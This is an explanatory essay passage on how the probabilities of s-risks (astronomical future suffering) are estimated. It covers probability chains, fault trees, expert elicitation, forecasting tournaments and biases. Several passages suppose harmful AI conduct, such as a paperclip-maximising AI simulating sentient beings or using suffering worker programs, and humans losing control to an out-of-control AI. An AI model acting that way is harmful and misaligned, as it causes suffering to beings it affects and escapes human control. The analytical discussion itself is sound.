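2. If so, somebody uses them to create digital minds in astronomical numbers (0.4).
3. If so, those minds can suffer (0.2).
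4. If so, they do suffer intensely, and nobody stops it (0.05).

The probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is then

If an outcome requires four events, its probability is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later event given the earlier ones: P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002.

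The advantage is that people can argue about each step separately. A philosopher of mind, for example, may be able to assess step 3 but not step 1. But errors in the steps multiply. If each of the four estimates may be wrong by a factor of two, the result may be wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16 in either direction, which gives a range from 0.000125 to 0.032.

That range is wide enough to change a ranking. If this were the probability of Scenario C, which involves a million units of suffering, C's expected suffering would be 2,000 units and it would still rank first, ahead of D with 1,000. At the bottom of the range, C would have 125 units and fall to third place, behind B with 200. At the top, it would have 32,000 units.

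Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the ends of the ranges overstates the uncertainty, because independent errors, like those in the four factors of magnitude, rarely all reach their extremes together. If each error is lognormal, the combined factor is 2 to the power √4, or 4, which gives a range of 0.0005 to 0.008. But if one pessimist supplies all four numbers, they may well all be too high, and the factor of 16 is then realistic.

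Real disagreements can be much larger. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous, and so did Fouchier. Both used the same model, multiplying the probability that somebody in a laboratory gets infected by the probability that the infection escapes and spreads, but Beard and colleagues report that the results were more than seven orders of magnitude apart. One dispute was about the data, since Fouchier thought the historical figures ignored modern safety standards. The choice between counting infections per laboratory and per worker also affects the result.

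### Steps that depend on each other

People often estimate the steps separately and forget the word "if". Suppose that in half of all futures there is fierce competition to build digital minds. In those futures, step 2 has a probability of 0.7 and step 4 a probability of 0.09. In the other half, the figures are 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are 0.4 and 0.05, exactly as in the chain, and their product is 0.02. But the probability that both steps happen is

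½ × (0.7 × 0.09) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.032.

Most of the futures in which somebody creates the minds are competitive, and the minds are more likely to be treated badly in those futures. The probability of step 4 given step 2 is therefore 0.08 rather than 0.05. If competition doesn't affect steps 1 and 3, the probability of the whole chain rises by 60%, to 0.0032.

The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Someone could divide step 4 into three smaller steps, such as the minds suffering intensely, nobody with power objecting, and the situation lasting. For the product of the three conditional probabilities to stay at 0.05, their geometric mean must be about 0.37. If 0.2 seems cautious enough for each, the product falls to 0.008, even though nobody has learned anything new about the future.

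### Missing routes

A chain covers only one route to an outcome. The chain above leaves out futures in which the AI arrives after 2050 and s-risks that involve animals instead of digital minds. So 0.002 is the probability of that one route, and the probability of astronomical suffering from any cause is at least as high.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss this problem for human extinction and related disasters caused by AI. One route they describe leads from a dangerous process through a civilisation-wide catastrophe to a failure to recover. In another, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without any sudden disaster. A chain that starts with an accident would leave out this second route, so they reject using a single formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access for every case. They also insist that each step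 needs its own evidence. For instance, showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that humanity would fail to recover from it.

Blocking one step reduces the risk from routes that need it, but other routes may remain. An international agreement against creating digital minds would block step 2 of the chain above if everybody kept to it, but it would not reduce the risk of wild animals suffering on other planets.

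A fault tree shows several routes at once. The analyst puts the bad outcome at the top and works backwards, with an "and" gate where several things must all go wrong and an "or" gate where any one is enough. At an "and" gate, independent probabilities multiply. At an "or" gate, two independent routes with probabilities *p* and *q* give

1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

If two independent routes to an outcome each have a probability of 0.002, the probability that at least one occurs is just under 0.004. Rowe and Beard describe a fault tree by Barrett and Baum in which an AI catastrophe requires six conditions. Someone has to estimate the probability of each condition by other means.

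Ordinary fault trees handle dependence badly. Bayesian networks handle it better, because each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of the events that influence it. The example with competition is a very small Bayesian network. In a larger one, new evidence about competition would change the probabilities of all the events connected with it. But the analyst has to fill in every table, and when evidence is scarce the result depends heavily on the priors. In 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no one who had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

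Large scientific models received the best ratings overall, though not for accessibility. Climate scientists, for example, can adapt existing models to look for extreme warming. But the catastrophic results are outliers, and experts disagree about whether to worry about them or treat them as failures of the model. Nobody has a comparable, well-tested model of how future civilisations treat the minds they create.

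### Models of conflict

Some s-risks might come from threats or wars between powerful actors, and game theory offers a way to model those. Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer. One reason they don't reach it is that neither side knows how much the other is willing to suffer.

Suppose two powers dispute a resource worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war. War would cost the first power 10 and the second power an amount *c*, which only the second power knows and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40. The first power makes a single offer.

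The second power expects 50 − *c* from fighting and rejects anything less. An offer of 50 would guarantee peace. With an offer of 50 − *d*, the first power keeps *d* more if the second accepts, but the probability of war is *d*/40. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *d*/40) × (50 + *d*) + (*d*/40) × 40 = 50 + 0.75*d* − *d*²/40,

which is highest when *d* is 15. So the first power offers 35 and accepts a 37.5% chance of war. If war cost it 30 instead of 10, its best offer would be 45 and the chance of war would be 12.5%. If it knew *c*, it would offer exactly 50 − *c* and there would be no war.

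The calculation is exact, but all the inputs are assumed, and the result holds only for two rational powers that keep their agreements. Real leaders also misjudge each other, break promises and act out of hatred. The probability of a war doesn't measure how much suffering it would cause. A model like this is more useful for finding out what changes the probability, in this case better information about the other side, than for producing a number to put in a ranking.

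### Asking experts

The inputs to an estimate are often people's opinions. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on judgments with no direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. In the simplest case, one person reflects and gives a number, as the astronomer Martin Rees did when he gave our civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century.

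Tonn and Stiefel (2013) compared ways to make such judgments more systematic. In evidential reasoning, as Beard and colleagues explain it, an assessor judges how strongly each piece of evidence supports each answer and may leave some of the probability unassigned. For example, evidence that humans adapt well might support a 30% probability that we survive the next thousand years and a 10% probability that we don't, with 60% unassigned. The assessor then combines these judgments by a fixed rule, so that others can see which evidence most affected the result.

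Another method starts from scenarios. For s-risks, an assessor would imagine one future with astronomical suffering and judge how representative it is, both of such futures and of all futures. They would repeat this until they thought they had covered most of the ways such suffering could happen, and then estimate what share of all futures those scenarios make up. The method's weakness is that the assessor may miss important scenarios. Baumann thinks the most important s-risks may be ones that nobody has imagined.

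Asking more people helps if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, because their errors then tend to cancel as the group grows. But people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers don't judge independently, and it isn't clear that each person is more likely to be right than wrong about the far future.

Averages of expert estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that superintelligent AI arrives and the probability that it causes a disaster if it does. The first says 0.9 and 0.1, the second 0.5 and 0.5, and the third 0.1 and 0.9. The median for each question is 0.5, and multiplying the two medians gives a 0.25 probability of disaster. But multiplying each expert's two estimates gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, and the median of those is 0.09.

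Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Nobody can set such questions about s-risks, and experts who forecast next year's events well may not be much better at forecasting the next millennium. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous answers with reasons. A facilitator summarizes these for the group, and the experts can revise their answers over one or more further rounds. They can learn from each other without knowing which answers came from famous experts, though they may still drift towards the majority view. The newer IDEA protocol lets experts argue directly and drops the aim of consensus.

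How an interviewer asks also affects the answer. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease couldn't be. He then asked what properties such a disease would need. Only one specialist still thought it impossible, and that one now argued that public health measures would always be sufficient. Interviewers might need the same patience with specialists who find s-risks too strange to discuss.

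### The 2026 Delphi study

Beard and colleagues had recommended more structured methods for AI in particular. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) have since carried out a Delphi study with 272 AI-risk experts from 37 countries, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

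For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm that it might do in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. An expert could record that a risk would probably do moderate harm but might do enormous harm, which they couldn't do with a single number.

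On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest probability at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. When the experts assumed that organisations and governments would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still gave five risks a probability above 10% and all 24 at least 5%.

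Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% probability and were independent, the probability of at least one would be 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. The experts did not estimate how the risks were connected.

The average grade can be misleading too. A risk that is certain to be substantial has an average grade of 3, and so does one with equal chances of being negligible and catastrophic. But on the study's scale for physical harm, the first means fewer than 100 deaths and the second means at least 500,000 expected deaths. In the study, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both had an average grade of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%. The probability of the top grade is more informative for ranking risks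 by expected harm, though that grade includes both a million deaths and human extinction.

A larger gap for s-risks is that none of the scale's ten areas of harm directly included harm to AI systems. One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, and the experts had to adapt the scale for human rights to rate it. Many found that difficult or interpreted the question differently, so Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures. They caution that the low ratings do not mean the experts thought the risk unimportant, and that the study probably undercounts harm to animals as well.

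One expert was more than 99.999% sure that nothing would come of the risk, but thought that in a remaining 0.0001% of cases, developers might instantly cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. That is a one-in-a-million chance, the same as Scenario D's, and it rounds to zero on a scale of whole percentage points.

### Tournaments, markets and the arrival of AI

In a forecasting tournament, people compete to predict events, and the organisers score them afterwards. The Good Judgment Project did this with more than 2,000 people and identified "superforecasters" who consistently did well. It used the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

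For rare events, such scores take a long time to become informative. Suppose one forecaster assigns each event in a set a probability of 0.002 and another assigns 0.032, the middle and top of the range for the chain. Over 100 comparable questions, the first expects 0.2 events and the second 3.2. A single question could hardly show which forecaster is more accurate, and nobody alive today will see even one question about a far-future s-risk resolved.

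Prediction markets estimate probabilities from prices. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, traders who think it has a 20% chance should be willing to pay up to 20 cents. Toby Ord has pointed out that a bet on human extinction could never pay out. A bet on an s-risk might pay out in theory, but long after the traders had died. Interest also distorts the price, since at 3% a year a guaranteed dollar in 100 years is worth only about 5 cents now. Beard and colleagues suggest that a philanthropist could compensate traders for lost returns, and that markets could cover near misses and related events instead.

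Tournaments and markets are therefore more useful for the early steps of a chain. One such step is the arrival of advanced AI, for which there are many forecasts, with very different results. Metaculus, a forecasting site, gives October 2032 for the first general AI system in its July 2026 list of AGI questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median probability of 80% that most of its expert panel will agree that such AI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

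Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's milestone is AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a different one, an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that he gives this roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. None of these events is exactly step 1 of the chain, so anyone who uses their probabilities for that step has to allow for the difference.

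If we allow for it roughly, the institute's figures suggest a probability of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by 2050. The Metaculus date suggests more than 0.5, and no probability can exceed 1. With the other steps unchanged, the chain's result would lie between 0.0016 and 0.004. A disagreement of almost two decades about the date therefore changes the result by at most a factor of 2.5, and an error in step 4 could easily be larger.

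The date could still affect the later steps. If such AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2050, people will have 22 fewer years to work out whether digital minds can suffer and make rules about how to treat them. Someone who expects an early arrival may have to raise the 0.05 in step 4 as well.

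## What probabilities have been given for s-risks, and how reliable are they?

Few people have published a probability for s-risks, and the published numbers measure different things. Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* comes closest to giving a probability for s-risks as a whole. According to Rozas, Baumann assigns them a probability "no lower than 0.001". The figure covers astronomical, unprecedented amounts of total suffering at any time in the future.

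One in a thousand is a lower bound, so somebody who thinks the true probability is 30% could accept it. A lower bound is enough for Baumann's argument that preventing s-risks is a priority, because the possible magnitudes are enormous. Ranking the scenarios, however, requires a probability for each one. If the whole 0.001 belonged to Scenario B, the expected suffering would be 2 units, but if it all belonged to Scenario D, it would be a million.

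In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel instead said that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". He defined s-risks as involving severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. He gave no number for either risk, and estimates of extinction from AI vary a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. If "not much more unlikely" means at most ten times less likely, s-risks would have a probability of at least about 0.04% based on the superforecaster figure and 0.3% based on the expert figure.

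Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. That estimate may already include some of the probability of an s-risk, because existential risks include some dystopias as well as extinction, as *Extinction of the human species* notes. Ord also warns that he means his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude.

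Daniel made the comparison because s-risks require little beyond what people worried about AI already expect. He named two technologies, superintelligent AI and artificial sentience. Artificial sentience is an extra requirement, but it may not lower the probability much. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% probability that they will exist by 2050. Neither estimate covers whether the minds would suffer, so Daniel's claim depends mostly on how their creators would treat them.

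### A 70% estimate of something else

Tomasik (2011, last updated 2019) gives a much higher number in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He thinks that if humans or their descendants colonise space, there is about a 70% chance that this will cause more suffering than it reduces.

This 70% figure assumes that colonisation happens and includes any increase in suffering, however small, so it is not the probability of an s-risk. If colonisation had a 20% probability, and half of the increases were astronomical, the result would be 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7%. Both of the added numbers are invented, and changing them could easily make the result ten times smaller.

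Tomasik's main reason is that most of the ways colonisation could reduce suffering have a counterpart that could increase it at least as much. For instance, settlers could bring animals from Earth to planets that have none, whereas they could rescue wild animals on other planets only if such animals exist, and nobody has found any. He also argues that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured far more could run orders of magnitude more computations, some of which might suffer.

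The remaining 30% comes partly from uncertainty about aliens. Suppose humans with human values would cause half a unit of suffering by colonising our region of the universe, and aliens would cause one unit. Humans might also lose control of the process, for example to an AI with arbitrary goals, and then it too would cause one unit. Let *Q* be the probability that humans lose control and *P* the probability that aliens come if we stay at home. Colonisation by us then leads to less expected suffering if

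*P* > *Q* + 0.5 × (1 − *Q*).

If *Q* is 0.5, aliens must be more than 75% likely to come, a probability Tomasik finds hard to defend. He also considers an out-of-control AI that is worse than the aliens and that they are as likely as we are to build. If such an AI would cause ten units of suffering, the threshold rises to about 95%, because human compassion then makes little difference to the total.

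The wording of the question matters at least as much as these calculations. Tomasik and others once answered a poll that asked whether colonisation would cause "net suffering". Tomasik meant the net change in suffering alone, but another participant thought it meant suffering minus happiness and gave a probability of 1%. The same participant gave a 99% probability that suffering itself would increase, and later withdrew both numbers. Tomasik thought the chance of more suffering than happiness was slightly below 50%, if a typical classical utilitarian did the weighing.

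In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik defends stating probabilities without a full argument, because each probability combines many facts, intuitions and heuristics. That is a good reason to publish them, but it also means that readers can't tell which facts and intuitions went in, or whether two people who give the same number have the same reasons. Aird, who compiled a public database of existential-risk estimates, asks readers to tell him if he has misread an estimate or left out context.

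The expert in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study who gave a one-in-a-million chance of extreme suffering was considering only the next five years, while Baumann's bound, which is about a thousand times higher, covers the whole future. The two estimates may not conflict, because if the risk stayed at one in a million every five years, it would add up to about one in a thousand after 5,000 years.

### Old causes on a larger scale

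The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* gives no probability and acknowledges that nobody can calculate one precisely. It argues that the probability of suffering far beyond anything known in history is too high to neglect.

One argument for taking s-risks seriously is that cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before, so only the scale would be new. This makes s-risks hard to dismiss as science fiction, but it doesn't establish how likely the increase in scale is. A cause that has operated for thousands of years without producing an s-risk might need an unlikely change in circumstances to produce one.

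The Center expects technology and population growth to bring about that change. Industrial technology made possible kinds of warfare that earlier generations could not have imagined, and new technology might do the same for the treatment of artificial minds. If there are vastly more beings, a disaster that affects a tiny fraction of them could still be astronomical in scale. One in a trillion of Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives would be 10⁴⁰ lives.

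The effect of population growth on the probability of an s-risk depends on how s-risks are defined. If the threshold is an absolute amount of suffering, a very large future population would almost certainly reach it, because even a tiny rate of misery would be enough. If the threshold is relative to expected future suffering, it rises with population too, because a larger population increases the expected suffering from every cause. People who define s-risks differently could therefore give very different probabilities even if they agree completely about what will happen.

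Daniel argues that a universe full of suffering could come about without anyone aiming for it, against the objection that the outcome is too specific for that. He agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering, but he thinks such an AI accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. For example, the first sentient AIs might be unable to use language, so people could make enormous numbers of them suffer without noticing.

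An AI might also cause suffering while pursuing a harmless goal. Daniel uses the stock example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might simulate sentient beings to improve its science, or to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens who could interfere with production. It might also use sentient worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. If several powerful agents compete for resources, they may harm each other in ways that all of them regret. Daniel points out that most wars and factory farms aren't the result of somebody valuing suffering for its own sake.

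These examples refute the objection as stated, since suffering can be widespread without anyone wanting it. But they don't show that we should expect suffering. Worker programs might learn well without feeling anything, and an AI could predict aliens' behavior with simulations too crude to be sentient.

### Do many unlikely routes add up?

Finally, the Center argues that s-risks could come about in many independent ways. Even if digital minds are impossible, for instance, people could still exploit animals on a vast scale. Each route may be very improbable, but humanity has to avoid all of them to avoid an s-risk.

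Suppose there are twenty routes and each has a probability of 0.1%. If they are independent, the probability that at least one of them occurs is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. That is twenty times Baumann's lower bound, even though no single route exceeds it.

But the routes may all depend on one condition, such as civilisation surviving long enough to control far more energy than it does now. Let this condition have a probability *c*, and suppose that once it holds, the routes are independent and each has a probability *r*. Then the probability of at least one is

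*c* × (1 − (1 − *r*)²⁰).

In every row of the table, *c* × *r* is 0.1%, so each route on its own is exactly as likely as before.

| Probability of the shared condition | Probability of each route if it holds | Probability of at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.98% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.82% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.88% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The last row shows how the argument can fail. If all twenty routes depend on one condition with a probability of 0.1%, and all of them follow once it holds, the total probability is 0.1%, the same as for one route. The twenty kinds of disaster would then occur together, so the magnitude might be larger.

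The second row is more favorable to the Center, since a shared condition with a probability of 10% lowers the total only from 1.98% to 1.82%. To defeat the argument, critics have to show that a condition shared by all the routes is very unlikely, not just that one exists. Few people would call advanced technology very unlikely. It is easier to make that case against a more specific condition, such as a permanent government that controls many star systems and cares nothing for its subjects.

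Either way, the total probability of twenty routes is at most twenty times that of a typical route. If each route has a probability of one in a billion, the total is at most one in 50 million. The argument can show that somebody who accepts 0.1% for each route should not treat the whole category as a one-in-a-thousand risk, but it isn't evidence for the 0.1% figure.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, criticises purely verbal risk assessments because they don't treat dependencies between risk factors systematically. The quantitative method she prefers starts from a complete set of known failure scenarios, or at least classes of scenario. That is possible for many engineered systems, but nobody can be confident that a set of s-risk scenarios is complete, and unknown routes to an s-risk may depend on some of the same conditions as the known ones.

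### Few agents want suffering

The case for a very low probability starts from the lack of direct evidence. Nobody has observed a digital mind in pain, a civilisation that has settled space, or an s-risk of any kind. This is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because we would not have observed any of these things yet even if an s-risk were certain to happen in the year 3000.

A better argument concerns motives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare what future agents will want with what we would want after careful reflection. Future agents' preferences could be parallel to ours (they value the same things), orthogonal (they care about things that are neutral to us), or anti-parallel (they value exactly what we think is bad). Because so many preferences are possible, orthogonal ones are far more likely than anti-parallel ones.

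Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people's preferences and behavior today support this view. Most people would prefer humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, while few have a general preference for suffering. Societies have rules against hurting others but hardly any against helping them. People cause a great deal of suffering, but mostly out of indifference or laziness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that all of this is hard to quantify.

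They also admit that the argument doesn't cover side effects. Agents whose preferences are orthogonal to ours could do terrible harm to beings they don't care about, and many of the best-known s-risks involve this kind of harm. The argument from motives therefore mainly lowers the probability of agential s-risks and has little effect on the probability of incidental ones. Conservationists, for example, want to preserve ecosystems and don't want animals to suffer, but an ecosystem spread to other planets would still contain suffering animals.

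Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern could have a large effect. If future people can create minds designed for extreme happiness or extreme misery, and many more people want the first kind, the happy minds may outweigh everything else. But their argument is about the balance of happiness and suffering, and by both Daniel's and Baumann's definitions, a future can be wonderful on the whole and still be an s-risk.

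People also disagree about how far good intentions will spread. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink considerably or end, because people care about more kinds of beings than they used to and because meat substitutes will probably become cheaper. They acknowledge that meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. Tomasik is less hopeful. He sees no reason to think that more intelligence will bring more compassion, since plenty of brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

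Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether the future's expected value is positive or negative, because they weigh animals differently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future that looks like the present spread across space. The expected value of this future was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number. If an insect has a millionth as many neurons as a human, a million such insects count as much as one human under the first weighting, but only a thousand are needed under the second. Forecasts of human behaviour can't settle which weighting to use.

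The argument from motives is good evidence that deliberate cosmic torture is unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that s-risks in general are very unlikely, because indifference is common and may be enough to cause them.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

All these estimates are long-range forecasts by people who know the subject well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how such forecasts turn out in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers 284 experts who made more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics over roughly two decades. On average, they did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

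Tetlock's result is a reason to distrust anybody who is nearly certain that s-risks won't happen, but it doesn't imply that s-risks have a 15% probability if experts call them impossible. He asked about things that might realistically happen within a few years, such as a change of government. If he had asked about cosmic disasters, experts would surely have been wrong less often when they called something impossible.

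Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can apparently improve forecasts over 25 years if things change slowly and the experts understand the causes. S-risks may lie centuries ahead, and nobody has shown that expertise helps over such long periods.

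The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the near-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and the experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

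The experts' figure was almost four times the superforecasters', but both groups badly underestimated the speed of progress. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Since many s-risks require advanced AI, this is some reason to raise the probability of the early steps, or at least to expect them sooner. It is not evidence about whether future people will be cruel or indifferent.

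The institute also found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected from AI. So we can't use short-term accuracy to settle the disagreement between the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

### Errors in both directions

Besides lacking information, forecasters make predictable mistakes. With s-risks, some of these make the estimate too high and others too low.

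Daniel and Baumann both mention availability, the tendency to rely on examples that come easily to mind. Daniel thinks it makes us underestimate s-risks, because there is no past example to remember. Baumann worries that a scenario described in detail will seem more typical than it is, so he goes through many possibilities briefly. Both can be right, since a person may underestimate s-risks as a whole while overestimating a particular scenario they have read about.

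Vivid detail causes a related mistake. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. The first group's typical estimate of the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations was 0.14%. The second group's typical estimate of the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the second scenario can only happen if the first does.

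S-risk scenarios are especially prone to this error because people need details to imagine them. Each added detail can only make a story less likely, but a story in which a company copies a sentient worker program a trillion times, a rival does the same, and both governments ignore the suffering for fear of falling behind may sound more plausible than the bare claim that digital minds will suffer on a vast scale.

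Unpacking a category into its parts can raise the total estimate. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate ones added up to 53%.

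The true figures were about 92% for natural deaths and 8% for unnatural ones, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. A list of twenty routes to an s-risk will probably raise people's estimates in the same way. The increase may correct for routes they had forgotten, or it may come from adding a little unjustified probability to each route. If readers gave each route 0.1% only because a lower number felt dismissive, the 2% total would be useless as an estimate of the risk.

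The opposite mistake is to overlook scenarios that aren't on the list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major reasons, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Baumann compares us to medieval scholars, who could hardly have predicted the atomic bomb. Anyone who adds up the probabilities of known s-risks and leaves little for unknown ones may be making the same mistake as the people in the study.

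In most fields, experience eventually corrects such errors. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain too often will soon notice that many of those days stay dry. Baumann points out that s-risks have no clear feedback loops of this kind.

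## How can scenarios be ranked when no single probability is justified?

When nobody can check a forecast, there may be no good reason to choose one probability over another. Scenario D's probability of one in a million was only an assumption. Suppose instead that the evidence supports only a range, from one in a billion to one in 10,000. D would contain a billion units of suffering, so its expected suffering lies between 1 and 100,000 units. At the bottom of the range D ranks third, just ahead of A, and at the top it ranks first. It passes B when its probability reaches one in 5 million, and C at one in 100,000.

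### Averaging over the range

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, uses the term "standard Bayesianism" for the view that it should be possible to model a person's beliefs by giving a precise probability to everything the person has considered. This includes the possibility that an oddly shaped object, whose physics nobody is sure about, will land on the side marked A.

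A Bayesian who is unsure of D's probability can decide how plausible each value in the range is and take the weighted average. If one in a billion and one in 10,000 were the only candidates and seemed equally plausible, D's probability would be about one in 20,000. Ranking by expected suffering requires only this average, however wide the range is.

One way to spread belief over such a wide range is to treat all orders of magnitude as equally likely. For a range from *a* to *b*, the mean is then

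(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b* / *a*) ≈ 0.0001 / 11.5 ≈ 0.0000087,

or 8.7 in a million. This gives D about 8,700 units of expected suffering and puts it second, close behind C with 10,000. The median is √(*ab*), about 0.32 in a million, which would give D only 316 units. The mean is so much higher because 90% of it comes from probabilities above one in 100,000, although there is only a one-in-five chance that D's probability is that high.

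This prior makes sense if D's probability is a product of several uncertain probabilities, because their errors multiply. It also gives consistent answers. Suppose D requires two independent steps with the same unknown probability. If we treat all orders of magnitude as equally likely, we get the same average for D whether we start from D's probability or a step's. If we instead treat all values as equally likely, the average is about 50,000 units when we start from D's probability and about 33,000 when we start from a step's.

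Greaves's *Cluelessness* discusses a general problem with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If somebody is about to take a book with a plain cover from a shelf, the probability that it is red seems to be ½ if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if we list every colour separately. Greaves thinks the principle is sound in some cases, though nobody has worked out exactly which.

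Several priors for D look reasonable, and they disagree about which scenario comes first.

| Prior for D's probability | D's expected suffering (units) | D's rank |
|---|---|---|
| All orders of magnitude equally likely | 8,700 | Second |
| Bell curve over the orders of magnitude, cut off at both ends of the range | 4,100 | Second |
| The same bell curve without the cut-off, so that 5% lies outside the range | 23,000 | First |
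| All values equally likely | 50,000 | First |

The upper end of the range matters most here too. If we keep the first prior and raise the upper end from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, D's expected suffering rises to about 72,000 units. If we instead leave the upper end at one in 10,000 and lower the bottom a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, D's expected suffering falls only to about 5,400 units.

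Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of answer is good enough. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, contrasts two views of the advice to calculate expected values and pick the best option. Greaves calls it the "sceptical response" and says it may turn out to be correct. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls it the "Naïve Response" because he thinks it understates how deep our uncertainty is. As Greaves describes the sceptical response, each person settles on their own probabilities by whatever means, so two people with the same evidence could rank C and D differently without either making a mistake.

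### Keeping the whole range

The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities, which means keeping every probability that the evidence allows and not averaging them. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton gives the example of asking a friend how likely it is to rain tomorrow. If the friend answered "0.50496847", you would think the answer was silly. Clifton infers that most people already accept some imprecision and disagree only about how much. A defender of precise probabilities could reply that the friend should have rounded to 0.5. Rounding works for rain but not in D's case, where the candidate probabilities differ by a factor of 100,000.

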